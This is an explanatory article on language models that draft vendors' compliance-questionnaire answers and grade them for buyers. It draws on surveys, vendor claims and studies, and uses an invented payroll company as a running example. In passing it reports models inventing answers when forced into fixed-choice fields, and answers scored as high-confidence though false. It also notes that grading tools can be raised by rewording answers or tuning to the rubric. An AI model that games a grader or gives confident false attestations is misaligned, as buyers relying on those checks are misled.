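# Language models filling out and grading AI compliance questionnaires

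## Compliance questionnaires and how language models came to answer and review them

A compliance questionnaire is a list of questions that a buyer, an insurer or an authority sends to an organization about its security or its handling of AI risk. Most go from a company that wants to buy software (the buyer) to a supplier that hopes to sell it (the vendor). The questions concern controls, which are specific safeguards such as encrypting laptops or testing an AI model before release. A vendor that replies "yes, we encrypt all laptops" has made an attestation, a formal statement that a control exists or works. People used to write and read these replies, but software firms now sell language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, that do both.

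### What the buyer wants to know

A buyer that loads its customer records into a vendor's product depends on safeguards it cannot inspect, so it asks the vendor about them. According to Lee (2025) in *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk*, an article for the compliance-automation company Vanta, the buyer uses the answers to learn what protections the vendor has, estimate how much risk the deal would add, and decide whether to accept it. Regulators also push companies to scrutinize their suppliers. KPMG's *Achieving resilience in third-party risk management* (2026) lists such rules from around the world, including the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act for the financial sector and guidance from the US banking agencies.

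*The trouble with security questionnaires*, a podcast episode by Callan and Soroko (2023), described forms that began with security and now cover much more. Buyers used to send them just before signing, but SecurityPal (2026), a firm that handles questionnaires for vendors, reports from reviews on its own platform that many now arrive before the buyer has drawn up a shortlist.

The vendor's security team does most of the work. Giles (2025), also writing for Vanta in *5 Steps of the Security Questionnaire Process to Automate Today*, says that lawyers handle the non-disclosure agreements that cover sensitive documents and specialists answer the detailed questions. Giles estimates that each questionnaire takes 5 to 15 hours, and large vendors may receive hundreds a month. The hours estimate is weakly supported, since another Vanta text, *3 time-consuming security functions to automate in 2025*,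 published by the Cloud Security Alliance, attributes it to conversations with Vanta's own customers.

The best numbers on the buyer's side are in ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026). ProcessUnity sells vendor-risk software, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 1,465 people who work on supplier risk for the report. Of these, 63% said that one assessment takes their team more than 40 hours, and 60% said that it takes four months or longer from launch to closure. Much of that time is spent waiting, as 60% also said that vendors typically need at least four months to reply. On average, 27% of vendors never reply. The average organization in the survey has 2,643 suppliers and assesses 36% of them.

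The person reading the answers often has little power to stop a purchase, even though the buyer can in principle reject the vendor, insist on fixes first, or accept the risk. *Answering "Dumb Security Questionnaires"* (ramimac, 2024), a practitioner's guide for vendors, warns that blocking a project with a strong sponsor inside the buyer takes "immense political capital", and that only a tiny share of the questions are real dealbreakers. ProcessUnity's survey fits that account. Only 16% of respondents said that 90% or more of the required fixes are complete before the vendor starts work, and 18% said that none are. Among those who get half or less done in time, 46% gave an immediate need for the vendor as a reason.

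### Forms, audit reports and certificates

Two standard forms dominate. The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, was developed in 2005 by the industry group Shared Assessments for judging many kinds of suppliers. The Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire, or CAIQ, comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, and contains more than 260 questions for cloud service providers. Many buyers still write their own questions. In ProcessUnity's survey, 26% of buyers use an industry-standard questionnaire, 25% write their own, 24% combine the two, and another 24% work from compliance rules. Vendors therefore answer the same question many times in slightly different words, which is a large part of why automation appealed to them.

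A completed SIG or CAIQ is a self-assessment, and the form doesn't require an outsider to check it. For a SOC 2 report, which is widely used in the United States, an independent accounting firm examines a service company's controls and gives an opinion on them, though the company writes part of the report itself. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers how they worked over a period, usually some months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organization hires a certification body to audit it against the standard and, if it passes, receives a certificate that lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. A Type II report shows which tests the accountant ran and which ones failed, while an ISO 27001 certificate shows little beyond a pass and the parts of the business audited.

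Buyers can ask for any of this as evidence, meaning whatever a vendor offers to show that a control exists, but the vendor writes much of what they use. In ProcessUnity's survey, 51% of respondents said that besides questionnaires they consult the vendor's documentation of its practices and policies, and 45% said they consult independent security ratings.

### Complaints older than language models

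Latacora's *Dumb security questionnaires* (2018) is typical of how security people talked about these forms years before a model could fill them out. Latacora, a consultancy that completes them for clients, joked that somebody wrote them all in the early 1990s and that IT departments had handed them down ever since. Its example was a request to document an "intrusion detection deployment", which applied to equipment that Latacora said nobody was installing any more. SecurityScorecard (2026), which sells an alternative, still complains of additions "that nobody has ever had the courage to remove". Gupta argues on a personal blog that buyers have no reason to cut questions, because sending a questionnaire takes them almost no effort while answering it takes days of a specialist's time.

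Better questions would fix that, but they would do less about vendors grading themselves. Latacora's post was partly a reply to the security writer Daniel Miessler, who had called self-assessment flawed in concept. Lee lists the consequences: the answers describe one moment and may be out of date by the time the contract starts, buyers have few ways to check them, and many buyers treat a returned form as a pass. Lee also reports that only 34% of people who manage supplier risk believe what vendors write, but names no source for the number. Anecdotes are easier to find. In Gartner's *What's your "hot take" when it comes to security questionnaires?*, an anonymous security chief writes, "We know that they are lying, they know that they are lying."

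True but uninformative answers may be a bigger problem than outright lies. The guide by ramimac tells vendors to answer in good faith, but also to keep their answers "satisfying but unobjectionable". A vendor that can satisfy the literal wording of a question need not guess what the buyer wanted to learn. For example, a vendor asked whether it has deadlines for patching high-risk vulnerabilities can answer yes without giving the deadlines or explaining how it decides which vulnerabilities are high-risk. The answer is true, but a buyer who does not follow up learns very little from it.

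Following up on answers takes staff, and vendor-risk programs have few. Ncontracts' *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2026 Survey Report* (2026) found that 63% of programs run on one or two dedicated employees, and Ncontracts also reports that more than half manage 300 or more vendors. The company sells risk software to banks and credit unions, and its sample was small: 173 financial-services professionals, according to MBA Newslink's *AI Vendor Risk Ties Cybersecurity as Top Concern for Financial Institutions*. Still, one person who sends a 260-question form to a hundred vendors would have 26,000 answers to review, too many to read closely. The software developer Kaplan-Moss took up Latacora's wish for a form of about ten basic questions, but added a condition: "If nobody's going to read the answers, don't waste your vendor's time."

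The complaint has lately become a sales argument. In *Nobody Trusts the Security Questionnaire. We Rely on It Anyway*, an opinion piece published by the trade publication SecurityWeek on October 28, 2026, Sravish Sridhar (2026) calls the process behind nearly every deal between businesses "a self-assessment the sender distrusts and the receiver accepts", and promises that a better basis for trust now exists. Sridhar has a stake in that claim. ISSA, an association of security professionals, lists Sridhar as founder and chief executive of TrustCloud, which helps companies answer security questionnaires faster with AI. In May 2026 TrustCloud (2026) also announced a product for buyers, meant to replace what it called "fundamentally broken" questionnaire-based reviews. Practitioners with no product to sell were making the same complaint in 2018, but the complaint is not evidence that the replacement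 works better.

### What the questionnaire is good for

A modest defence of questionnaires is that they leave a written record. Instead of only a salesperson's assurances, the buyer has a dated statement that particular controls exist, and can point to it when something goes wrong. Gupta notes that a wrong answer creates contractual exposure. Some answers bind the vendor less firmly than others. As ramimac points out, a promise to "explore" an improvement is not binding until it is in a contract. Dropbox once considered writing questionnaire items directly into its contracts, but the practice has not spread beyond a few key terms.

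Filling out a questionnaire can also help a vendor find weaknesses in its own security. Somebody who has to state how fast the company cuts off a departing employee's access must go and find out, and may discover that it takes too long. ramimac describes committing to build the missing control as one response to an awkward question, but recommends changing a security program only for the largest and most strategic deals. This benefit depends on a person investigating. If a model drafts the answer from last year's policy, the vendor completes the questionnaire without anyone checking how fast access is cut off.

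Hardly anyone knows whether questionnaires prevent breaches. In the ProcessUnity survey, 53% of respondents rated their assessments as effective, but only 49% measure effectiveness at all, most often by counting completed assessments. About 90% of organizations had at least one breach or security incident through a supplier in the past year, and ProcessUnity concludes from this that respondents' confidence has no basis. The data are not enough to support that conclusion, because respondents were not asked whether the suppliers behind the incidents were among the 36% that buyers assess or the 64% that they skip.

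### From answer libraries to language models

Vendors were the first to automate, starting with libraries of approved answers. When a new form arrived, a team searched its library and pasted in the closest match. Many vendors also opened a trust center, a web page where prospective customers can get audit reports and standard answers. Security Boulevard's *The ultimate security questionnaire guide for vendors* (2023) presents this as a way to avoid answering each client separately. Matching software then took over the searching. By 2024 TrustCloud was advertising, in a post carried by SecuritySenses, that its AI pre-filled up to 80% of a questionnaire and that a new version would write new answers from the vendor's own records as well as find old ones. The 80% is the company's own figure, and it counts all answers filled in, whether or not they were correct.

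Giles describes what had become the usual process by 2025. The vendor gathers its policies, audit reports and past replies in one place, a model uses them to draft an answer to each question, and staff review, approve and submit the answers. The model also bases its tone partly on earlier responses, so if those were "satisfying but unobjectionable", the new ones probably will be too. The tools have since reached organizations that issue certificates. HITRUST, which runs a cybersecurity certification program, added an AI questionnaire-response tool to its MyCSF platform in October 2026 (Catugal, 2026, *HITRUST adds AI security tools & third-party risk updates*).

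Buyers first automated the administrative work around the answers. A guide from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, recommends automating reminders, triage and the sending of forms. It also describes software that flags high-risk responses, such as a claim that no data will be shared when the nature of the deal implies otherwise, and calls for human oversight of key decisions. In October 2024, ramimac complained that the only apparent advance in five years was that language models now wrote the questionnaires, filled them out and judged the results.

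How many organizations work this way is hard to pin down. ProcessUnity's survey gives the firmest number for buyers: 44% of respondents said that their organizations have adopted AI tools in their vendor-risk programs (19% fully, 25% partly). The press release from ProcessUnity (2026) put adoption at 50%, which matches the report's figure for North America alone. Other surveys scatter widely around it:

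- KPMG questioned 851 people in 2025 and found more than half of organizations "exploring" AI for this work, with 22% finding it very effective. Only 15% had high confidence in the data underneath.
- Panorays' *Are traditional vendor questionnaires failing cybersecurity teams* reports that 66% of security chiefs have adopted "AI-powered alternatives" to streamline assessments. Panorays sells such alternatives.
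- Deloitte's *Third-party risk management survey*, which is undated, found only a small percentage using AI to understand their exposure to suppliers.

"Exploring", "adopted" and "using" are different thresholds, and that alone could explain much of the spread. ProcessUnity's question also covered AI tools of every kind, so a program that sends reminders to late vendors counts as much as a grading model, a language model that reviews, scores or flags the answers. The 44% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of those buyers who had a model reading answers when the survey ran, and the true share could be far lower. When buyers were asked for the main benefits, realized or expected, 53% chose freeing staff for higher-value work and 34% chose a lower likelihood of a breach.

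There is even less data on the use of language models to answer questionnaires, and it comes from companies that sell this service. SecurityPal's *2026 Assurance Insights Report* (2026) says that use of its AI copilot more than doubled in a year. This figure covers only SecurityPal's customers, who already paid for help with questionnaires, and without a starting number it doesn't show what share of vendors use such tools.

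### From control to decision

Five links now join a safeguard inside the vendor to a signature at the buyer. Laptop encryption can serve as the example.

1. **Control.** The vendor's IT staff turn on disk encryption.
2. **Document.** Somebody writes a policy that requires encryption on every laptop, or exports a log of the machines that have it.
3. **Answer.** The answering model, the one that drafts the vendor's replies, finds the policy and writes "Yes, we encrypt all company laptops."
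4. **Grade.** The buyer's grading model compares the reply with the buyer's requirements, and perhaps with the policy, and marks it as satisfactory.
5. **Decision.** The buyer signs, asks for changes, or declines.

Suppose the policy is real but forty laptops were never encrypted. The model's reply is then a faithful answer, because it agrees with the document it came from, but it is also a false yes, meaning it states that a control is in place when it is not. The grading model finds that the reply matches the policy, and the buyer can sign even though nobody on either side has checked a laptop.

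## How a language model fills out a questionnaire

Most answering tools rely on retrieval-augmented generation. The software first retrieves passages from the vendor's documents that seem relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. The question "Do you run a penetration test every year?" shows how this works and where it can go wrong. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to try to break into its systems and report how far they got.

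The vendor in this example is Larkfield, an invented payroll-software company. Its security policy contains the sentence "Larkfield engages an independent firm to test its production systems every twelve months." Larkfield has never run such a test. The engineer who was going to arrange the first one left, and nobody took over the job.

### From spreadsheet to draft

The questionnaire reaches Larkfield as a spreadsheet, with the question in row 87 next to a dropdown menu (yes, no, not applicable) and a comment box. The software has to work out which cells hold questions and where the answers go, which is difficult because formats vary widely. Anand (2026), in *We built an AI to fill security questionnaires*, reports that one customer of Scrut Automation, a compliance-software company, received forms in 47 formats in a single quarter. Scrut's first parser could read about 60% of incoming formats.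 Its engineers rebuilt it three times before they settled on having the AI find the questions itself. The software also has to recognize when a field requires a file, such as an incident response plan, instead of text.

Forms often repeat questions. *RFP responder*, a demonstration app from the workplace search company Glean, merges two questions only when they are exact duplicates, because similarly worded questions can be about different controls.

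Before the form arrived, the software had already cut Larkfield's documents into short passages. An embedding model turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The embedding model now does the same with the question. The software then compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p*, usually by cosine similarity:

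$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question's vector is (3, 4) and the vector for the sentence on penetration testing is (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A passage on laptop encryption at (5, 0) gets 15/25, or 0.6. The software ranks the penetration-testing sentence first and passes it to the model.

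A high similarity score means that two texts are about similar things, but answering a questionnaire also depends on what each question assesses. In *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Nour Eldin, Sellami and colleagues (2026) give the example of two questions about access control, one on whether a documented policy exists and the other on whether anyone reviews access rights periodically. Similarity search tends to group them together, although the first concerns a document and the second a practice. The researchers added labels for what each question assesses, then searched a collection of questions by label. Their method scored 75 out of 100, against 70 for ordinary vector search and 58 for keyword search. The evidence is thin because the test used three queries and a language model as the judge, but human raters also preferred the labelled version on the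 one query they saw.

The model receives the question, the best-matching passages and some instructions. For Larkfield it selects "Yes" and writes in the comment box, "An independent firm tests our production systems every twelve months."

Many tools search other sources before policies. Scrut began with plain retrieval, and according to Anand the answers sounded plausible about 70% of the time, while the rest ranged from subtly wrong to dangerous. The current version searches a library of human-approved answers first, then policies, then collected evidence, then old questionnaires. *Why We Rebuilt an Answer Engine That Was Already 95% Accurate* (2026), from the questionnaire software company Conveyor, describes a more elaborate approach that was still in beta. The model reads the whole form and makes a plan, then passes the questions to sub-agents that can search several times and try again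 if an answer looks incomplete. An agent working on row 87 could look for a test report as well as a policy, but it would find no report. Whether it treats the missing report as a warning depends on how its developers set it up.

### Confidence, review and reuse

The tool attaches the policy to the draft as its source and adds a confidence rating. Conveyor's rating is green for an exact match with a previously approved answer, blue for a confident answer from strong sources, and yellow for an answer with partial or ambiguous sources. Conveyor says that green answers are safe to send automatically, that blue ones are often safe, and that a person should review yellow ones.

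Larkfield's answer would probably come out blue. Its source is official and exactly on topic, and every claim in the draft matches the policy. Glean's app also requires that somebody has approved the source for use with customers, and Larkfield's policy would meet that condition. In Glean's sample questionnaire of 20 rows, 10 get well-supported answers, 2 get drafts with a warning and 8 go to an expert. The sample replays recorded responses, so those numbers illustrate the design but don't measure its performance.

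A confidence score is useful only if it tracks correctness, so that about 85% of the answers marked 85% are right. Anand lists this among the problems that Scrut has not solved. SecurityPal's *Everyone Measures AI Accuracy. We Measured What the Experts Did With It* (2026) describes a tool that answered "No", with 72% confidence, when asked whether a service included any AI. The service did, and the tool also got all thirteen follow-up questions that depended on that answer wrong, with 90% confidence. Across the questionnaire, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.15. SecurityPal sells human review and reported on only one questionnaire, so this doesn't establish how common such failures are, but it does show how a vendor could unintentionally hide an entire AI system from a buyer.

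Products differ in how much human review they require. ProcessUnity requires a user to review and accept every generated answer. Vanta has an optional setting that automatically approves any generated answer that isn't flagged. Conveyor reports that its larger customers want "touchless" answering, in which a salesperson or even the buyer submits a questionnaire and gets it back completed within minutes, without human review.

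Even a reviewer might not catch Larkfield's error. The answer in row 87 is fluent and has a matching policy beside it, so a reviewer would have no reason to object unless they happened to know that the test never took place.

After approval, the software writes the answer into the buyer's form, and the vendor can save it for reuse. Vanta's *Getting started with questionnaire automation* describes an option to import new and edited answers into the library once a questionnaire is complete. At Scrut, an accepted answer joins the library as a "verified response", which Anand says gives the tool a higher-confidence source for similar questions. If Larkfield's tool works this way and uses Conveyor's colours, the next buyer who asks the same question gets a green answer. The rating goes up because somebody approved the earlier answer, even though Larkfield still hasn't run a penetration test.

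### What researchers have measured

Reza, Syed and colleagues presented an early design called QuestSecure in *RAG for Effective Supply Chain Security Questionnaire Automation* (2024). They split German-language guidelines, questionnaires and other files from Germany's federal IT security agency into chunks and had a Llama or Mistral model answer from retrieved chunks. They compared ten configurations, which differed in chunk size, retrieval method, model and the placement of instructions in the prompt.

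Reza and colleagues mainly measured how closely each answer resembled a reference answer. On BertScore, which compares texts by meaning, QuestSecure got 0.692 and the baseline got 0.643. The other eight configurations scored between 0.674 and 0.691, so most of the configuration choices made little difference. Resemblance is also a poor test of yes-or-no answers, since "we test every year" and "we don't test every year" share nearly all their words. For three configurations, the researchers had another language model rate the answers on four qualities. Faithfulness to the retrieved text scored lowest for all three, at 3.5 for QuestSecure and below 2.4 for the other two, while QuestSecure scored 4.5 for relevance. The models were weak even for 2024, and the researchers regretted having no access to GPT-4. Current models should do better on faithfulness, but the study didn't test whether any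 answer was true of a company.

*Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024), a paper by IBM researchers, describes a system in which a model infers answers to a compliance questionnaire from a statement of what an organization wants to do with AI, such as run a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. Typical questions cover the category of task, the input the AI will receive and whether the context includes personal information. The user checks the suggested answers, and a model then uses them to identify risks and rate their severity.

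For the test, a language model invented 42 intended uses along with answers, and people validated the answers. IBM's small Granite model, with 8 billion parameters, then filled out the questionnaire.

| Type of question | Accuracy with no examples in the prompt | Accuracy with worked examples | Accuracy when the user picks from several suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropdown | 40% | 73% | 91.5% |
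| Yes or no | 60% | 81% | not reported |
| Free text | 73% | 81% | 90.5% |

Worked examples clearly helped. The scoring in the last column is lenient, though, because it counts a question as correct when the suggestions include the right answer and at most two others, as if the user would always pick the right one. The model still got about one in five yes-or-no questions wrong. If it wrongly answers that no personal information is involved, later steps may underweight privacy risks.

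The model is also limited by the information it has. A sentence about a planned chatbot can show that it will handle medical data, but not whether anyone has tested it for bad advice. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), a later paper on the catalogue of risks that IBM's system uses, still treats human oversight and manual verification as essential for compliance. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes a tool for the supervised test environments that regulators set up for AI. The tool uses a single call to a language model to turn a completed form into a standard profile of the AI system, and here too people can correct the result by hand.

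The most informative recent test is in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026). Saha and Shukla took 1,007 controls from NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue, and had their system, PACE, judge whether the security policies of two real organizations covered each one fully, partly or not at all. Measured against experts' verdicts, PACE's F1 score, which penalizes both missed items and wrong inclusions, was 88.5% for one organization and 82.3% for the other. PACE had to find relevant passages and also judge whether they were sufficient, because a policy might require access reviews without naming who does them or how often.

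Saha and Shukla distinguish a documented control from one that works in practice. PACE could mark Larkfield's policy as full coverage of yearly penetration testing, and an expert reading the same policy would agree. Both would be right about the policy, and their agreement would count as a success in the score, whether or not Larkfield actually does the testing.

### What counts as accurate

Vendors advertise higher numbers than these, partly because they count different things. Conveyor says many of its customers reach 95% accuracy and some reach 99%. In its documentation, it more cautiously claims that accuracy is "typically" above 90%, and that the hallucination rate on security questionnaires is 0.1% when the customer has a strong answer library. None of these figures comes with a published test that an outsider could repeat.

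Conveyor's documentation defines a hallucination as a statement that appears in none of the sources, and an inaccuracy as an answer that uses a source faithfully when the source is wrong, outdated, in conflict with another or a poor fit for the question. By these definitions, Larkfield's false yes is not a hallucination. Even if the 0.1% rate is exactly right, a buyer can't use it to judge how often answers like this one occur.

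The broader accuracy figure might not reflect this error either. Conveyor tests new versions against a "gold-standard answer set", and also samples and scores live answers. If someone bases the gold-standard answer about penetration tests on the policy, the false yes is marked correct. A test could detect the error only if somebody had first found out what the company actually did, which would take far longer than writing an answer key from documents.

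Vanta advertises a 95% acceptance rate for its suggested answers. This is a fair measure of how much typing the tool saves, but not of how accurate the answers are. Larkfield's answer would count towards the 95%. A reviewer can accept an answer because it is true, because it matches the policy, or because they are rushing to finish a long questionnaire.

SecurityPal argues that 95% accuracy is not reassuring, because it means ten wrong answers on a 200-question form, and one of them might say that the vendor encrypts data when it doesn't. It prefers to record whether its own experts send, fix or discard each draft. That is a better measure than an acceptance rate alone, because the experts are trained and some errors are obvious to them. But they still work mostly from what the customer gives them. An outside expert who has Larkfield's policy but no test report might or might not ask for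 the report.

Claims about speed are even harder to check. Responsive's *Understanding AI vendor questionnaire software in 2026* promises 60–80% shorter response times but doesn't explain where the figure comes from. It also sensibly advises customers to demand specific accuracy figures instead of marketing claims.

### Six kinds of error

Answers can go wrong in at least six ways, and progress in AI helps with some much more than with others.

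| Error | Example | Do better models and retrieval help? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | The answer names a testing firm that no document mentions | Yes, a lot |
| Stale source | The answer describes a data centre that the vendor left last year | Only if a newer document exists |
| Wrong product or scope | The test covered the web app, and the buyer wants the mobile app | Yes, if the documents state the scope |
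| Policy read as practice | The policy requires a yearly test, and the answer claims that one takes place | Not if the policy is all there is |
| Qualified answer turned into a plain yes | "Yearly, except for systems we acquired in 2025" becomes "Yes" | Yes, if the form leaves room for the exception |
| Different answers to reworded questions | "Do you test every year?" gets a yes, and "When was your last test?" gets "not available" | Partly |

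The design of a form can cause a language model to invent details. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models on questions that they could not answer from the input, such as how people had reacted to a social-media post whose replies were missing. When GPT-5.5 could reply in ordinary prose, it declined to characterize the reaction 98% of the time. When it had to choose from a fixed list of values in a required field, it invented an answer in all 40 trials. When the list included "insufficient evidence", it chose that option every time. The nine smaller open models mostly ignored the option and invented an answer.

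A dropdown with only "Yes" and "No" is the same kind of field, although this experiment did not test compliance forms. In a second experiment, on support calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in 20 out of 20 trials when it had to choose from a list. Where it could type freely, it never invented a quotation and wrote that none was available. Vendors can therefore avoid some false answers by letting the model leave a field blank. They still need to test whether a particular model leaves fields blank when allowed to, because Usman found large differences even within one family of models, and those differences did not track model size.

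Fixed choices also leave no room for exceptions. A model may find the sentence about the systems acquired in 2025 and still have nowhere to record it. People who write answer keys also leave out exceptions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a test question in which an employer announces 25 redundancies without a full consultation, and someone on the employees' side asks whether that is acceptable. The stored answer was an unconditional yes, although the policy tells employers that they should always consult, so a model that gave a more careful answer would have lost marks.

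Scope errors often begin with a vague question. Anand's example is "Describe your encryption practices", which could refer to stored data, data in transit, backups, databases or staff laptops. Scrut's tool used to pick one reading and was right about half the time. It now shows the user several readings with an answer for each, and Anand says this change improved accuracy more than any model upgrade did. Users can also tag documents by topic or type of customer, so the tool searches only the relevant ones.

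Rewording a question matters because it changes which passages the software finds. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) measured this on technical documentation for a large industrial system. The right passage was among the first four results for 41% of accurately worded questions, but only 19% of inaccurately worded ones. Questionnaires have the same problem because buyers phrase the same question differently. Inconsistent answers can usefully expose a gap, though. Larkfield's policy doesn't give the date of its last penetration test, so if a buyer asks for it, a tool that doesn't guess will pass the question to a person.

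Studies from other fields suggest that errors in finding and reading information will keep decreasing. *MatClaw* (2026) tested successive models on 300 questions about a materials-science software library. Without retrieval, a model from February 2025 answered 76.3% correctly and one from December 2025 answered 90.0%. With retrieval, the newer model reached 98.7%. *Archi* (2026) compared two ways of using the same model at the CMS particle-physics experiment. People rated its answers 2.45 out of 5 when it worked from a single retrieval and 3.74 when it worked as an agent, although they rated the single-retrieval version on fewer questions. This result supports Conveyor's decision to move to agents.

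The gains should only partly carry over to questionnaires. A software library's documentation normally describes what the code does, and anyone in doubt can run the code, whereas a security policy describes what a company intends to do, which its people may not do. With better retrieval, the model is more likely to find Larkfield's policy, and a better model reports the policy more exactly, so both make the model more likely to give the false yes. Stale sources limit the gains in a similar way. Conveyor's software can flag two documents that conflict, but it has no conflict to flag if nobody has written down that the data centre moved.

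A tool could still handle row 87 better without more information about Larkfield. Its developers could prevent it from answering questions about practice from a policy alone, and require a dated test report or, for some controls, a reading from the live system. Larkfield's tool would then leave the field blank, and someone would have to look for the report. This rule would produce many more blanks, including for vendors that ran the test but filed the report where the software can't search, and customers who pay for touchless answering may not want that.

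## How a language model grades the answers

Larkfield returns the form to the buyer with "Yes" in row 87 and a sentence saying that an independent firm tests its production systems every twelve months. If the buyer uses a grading model, the buyer's software loads the form and any attachments, such as policies and a SOC 2 report. The buyer also supplies a rubric that lists what an adequate answer to each question must contain.

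The software then goes through the controls one at a time. It retrieves the relevant passages from the attachments and gives them to the model, along with the question, Larkfield's answer and the rubric entry. The model marks the control as met, partly met or unmet, writes a short justification, and flags gaps such as a missing report. It then proposes a risk rating based on all the verdicts and on what the buyer plans to entrust to the vendor, which a person can accept or change.

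For row 87, the rubric matters more than the model. Suppose the rubric entry reads "An independent firm tests the vendor's systems at least once a year." Larkfield's answer matches it almost word for word and is consistent with the attached policy, so any competent model will mark the control as met. If the entry instead requires the date of the last test, its scope and a summary of the results, the same model should mark the control as partly met and flag the missing report.

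### An early case at Mercari

Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace, automated part of its vendor reviews in 2024. Wray and Giroux (2024) described the method in *LLMs at Work* and published the code. For vendors with lower-risk services, Mercari skips the questionnaire. Instead, a program gives GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about 32 basic questions, and follow-ups can bring the total to 100. For each question, the model can search Google, read the vendor's public pages, search again if those pages don't help, and then write an answer. A full run costs about $10. The model also writes a detailed report and an executive summary, but Mercari's staff decide whether to approve the vendor.

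The model attaches a confidence score to each answer, and a score of zero means it found nothing usable. When a report has a few low scores, the reviewers ask the vendor only those questions. When it has many, they send a full questionnaire. The score therefore measures whether the vendor has published an answer, and a false answer can score 100%. Wray and Giroux concede that nothing on a vendor's website proves that the vendor is secure, but they argue that its replies to a questionnaire would be no more trustworthy. That is fair, although reviewers can use a questionnaire to ask for details that a vendor has no reason to publish.

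Their demonstration, on a fictitious payments company, contains an error that they don't mention. The model reports with 100% confidence that the company complies with version 3.2.1 of PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. The industry had retired that version in March 2024, months before the run. The executive summary leaves out the version number, and Mercari's reviewers usually read only the summary.

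Mercari estimates that it cut the person-hours per review by about half. This estimate includes the effect of "numerous other improvements" to the process as well as the model, so the model's share of the reduction is unknown.

### A badge for a self-assessment

The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes the CAIQ, runs a public registry called STAR where vendors post their completed forms. A Level 1 listing is a self-assessment, while a Level 2 listing requires an outside audit (Cloud Security Alliance, *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*). In June 2025 the alliance launched Valid-AI-ted, a tool that uses a language model to grade Level 1 forms against the alliance's guidance on implementing each control (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

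The vendor receives a private report with a score for every question and every domain (a group of related controls). If it passes, it gets a badge for its registry listing and its own website. Alliance members can submit for free as often as they like. Non-members pay $595 for up to ten attempts within a year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Submit to the STAR Registry*. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced in August 2025 that Google Cloud had earned the first badge. RegScale, which sells compliance software, scored 97.7%, according to TechIntelPro's *RegScale Achieves CSA STAR Valid-AI-ted Designation* (2025). The launch announcement gives no pass mark, so the badge alone doesn't show how well a vendor scored.

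In that announcement, the alliance says a pass gives assurance that the vendor did the self-assessment "with care and achieved a robust security baseline." A pass could plausibly show care, since a model can tell a careful answer from a sloppy one, but the text of a form cannot establish how secure the vendor actually is. In *Valid-AI-ted*, Reavis (2025), the alliance's chief executive, more modestly calls the tool a "quality check" and describes a registry that draws evidence from system configurations and audit logs as a future goal.

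For now, the tool grades what the vendor wrote. Larkfield could probably raise its score by adding a month and the name of a testing firm to its answer, even if no one had run the test. The alliance intends vendors to respond to the feedback on each control by fixing the control, but a vendor's next score may also rise if it only rewrites its answer. Companies that license the alliance's list of controls can also get the rubric and the prompts, so a maker of answering tools could tune its product to them.

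The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the badge as automated validation "without a third-party audit", and the alliance does not present it as a substitute for one. To reach Level 2 in the program for AI services, a vendor needs both outside assurance and a form that has passed Valid-AI-ted. The launch announcement calls the scoring "objective, accurate, and rapid" but reports no test of its accuracy.

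### Five models and fifty people

Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, tested models on a task close to a buyer's. They wrote 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures, and answered them on behalf of an invented mid-sized technology company. They modelled the answers on real assessments, in which vendors tend to be positive but admit some limitations. For example, they wrote that the company had inventoried about 85% of its software and updated the list by hand.

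Five models and 50 people rated the risk of each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model rated every answer five times in separate conversations, and the researchers averaged the results. The people were volunteers from companies, universities and research institutions. Half had at least ten years' experience, and 32 were senior staff or specialists.

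| Rater | Average over 18 answers | Software inventory | Penetration testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior staff and specialists (32) | 3.87 | 6.22 | 3.59 |
| Other participants (18) | 3.12 | 4.33 | 2.78 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | 5.30 | 2.80 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 3.60 | 1.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | 3.20 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | 5.80 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | 3.40 | 0.80 |

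The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the people's 3.60. In Pinto and colleagues' results, ChatGPT's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the 18 less senior participants (p = 0.32), although they write that every gap between a model and a group of people was statistically significant.

The penetration-testing answer is similar to Larkfield's. It describes a program with "regular tests" by specialized teams but gives no date and mentions no report. Four of the five models rated its risk at 1.6 or lower.

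The paper's conclusion that models underestimate risk assumes that the people's ratings were right, but the company was invented, so there is no true level of risk to compare them with. Only 21 of the 50 participants worked in information security, including five in risk management. The instructions were also to give a rating "based on your expertise", with no explanation of what a 3 or a 7 meant, so a model could judge an answer the same way a person did and still choose a lower number.

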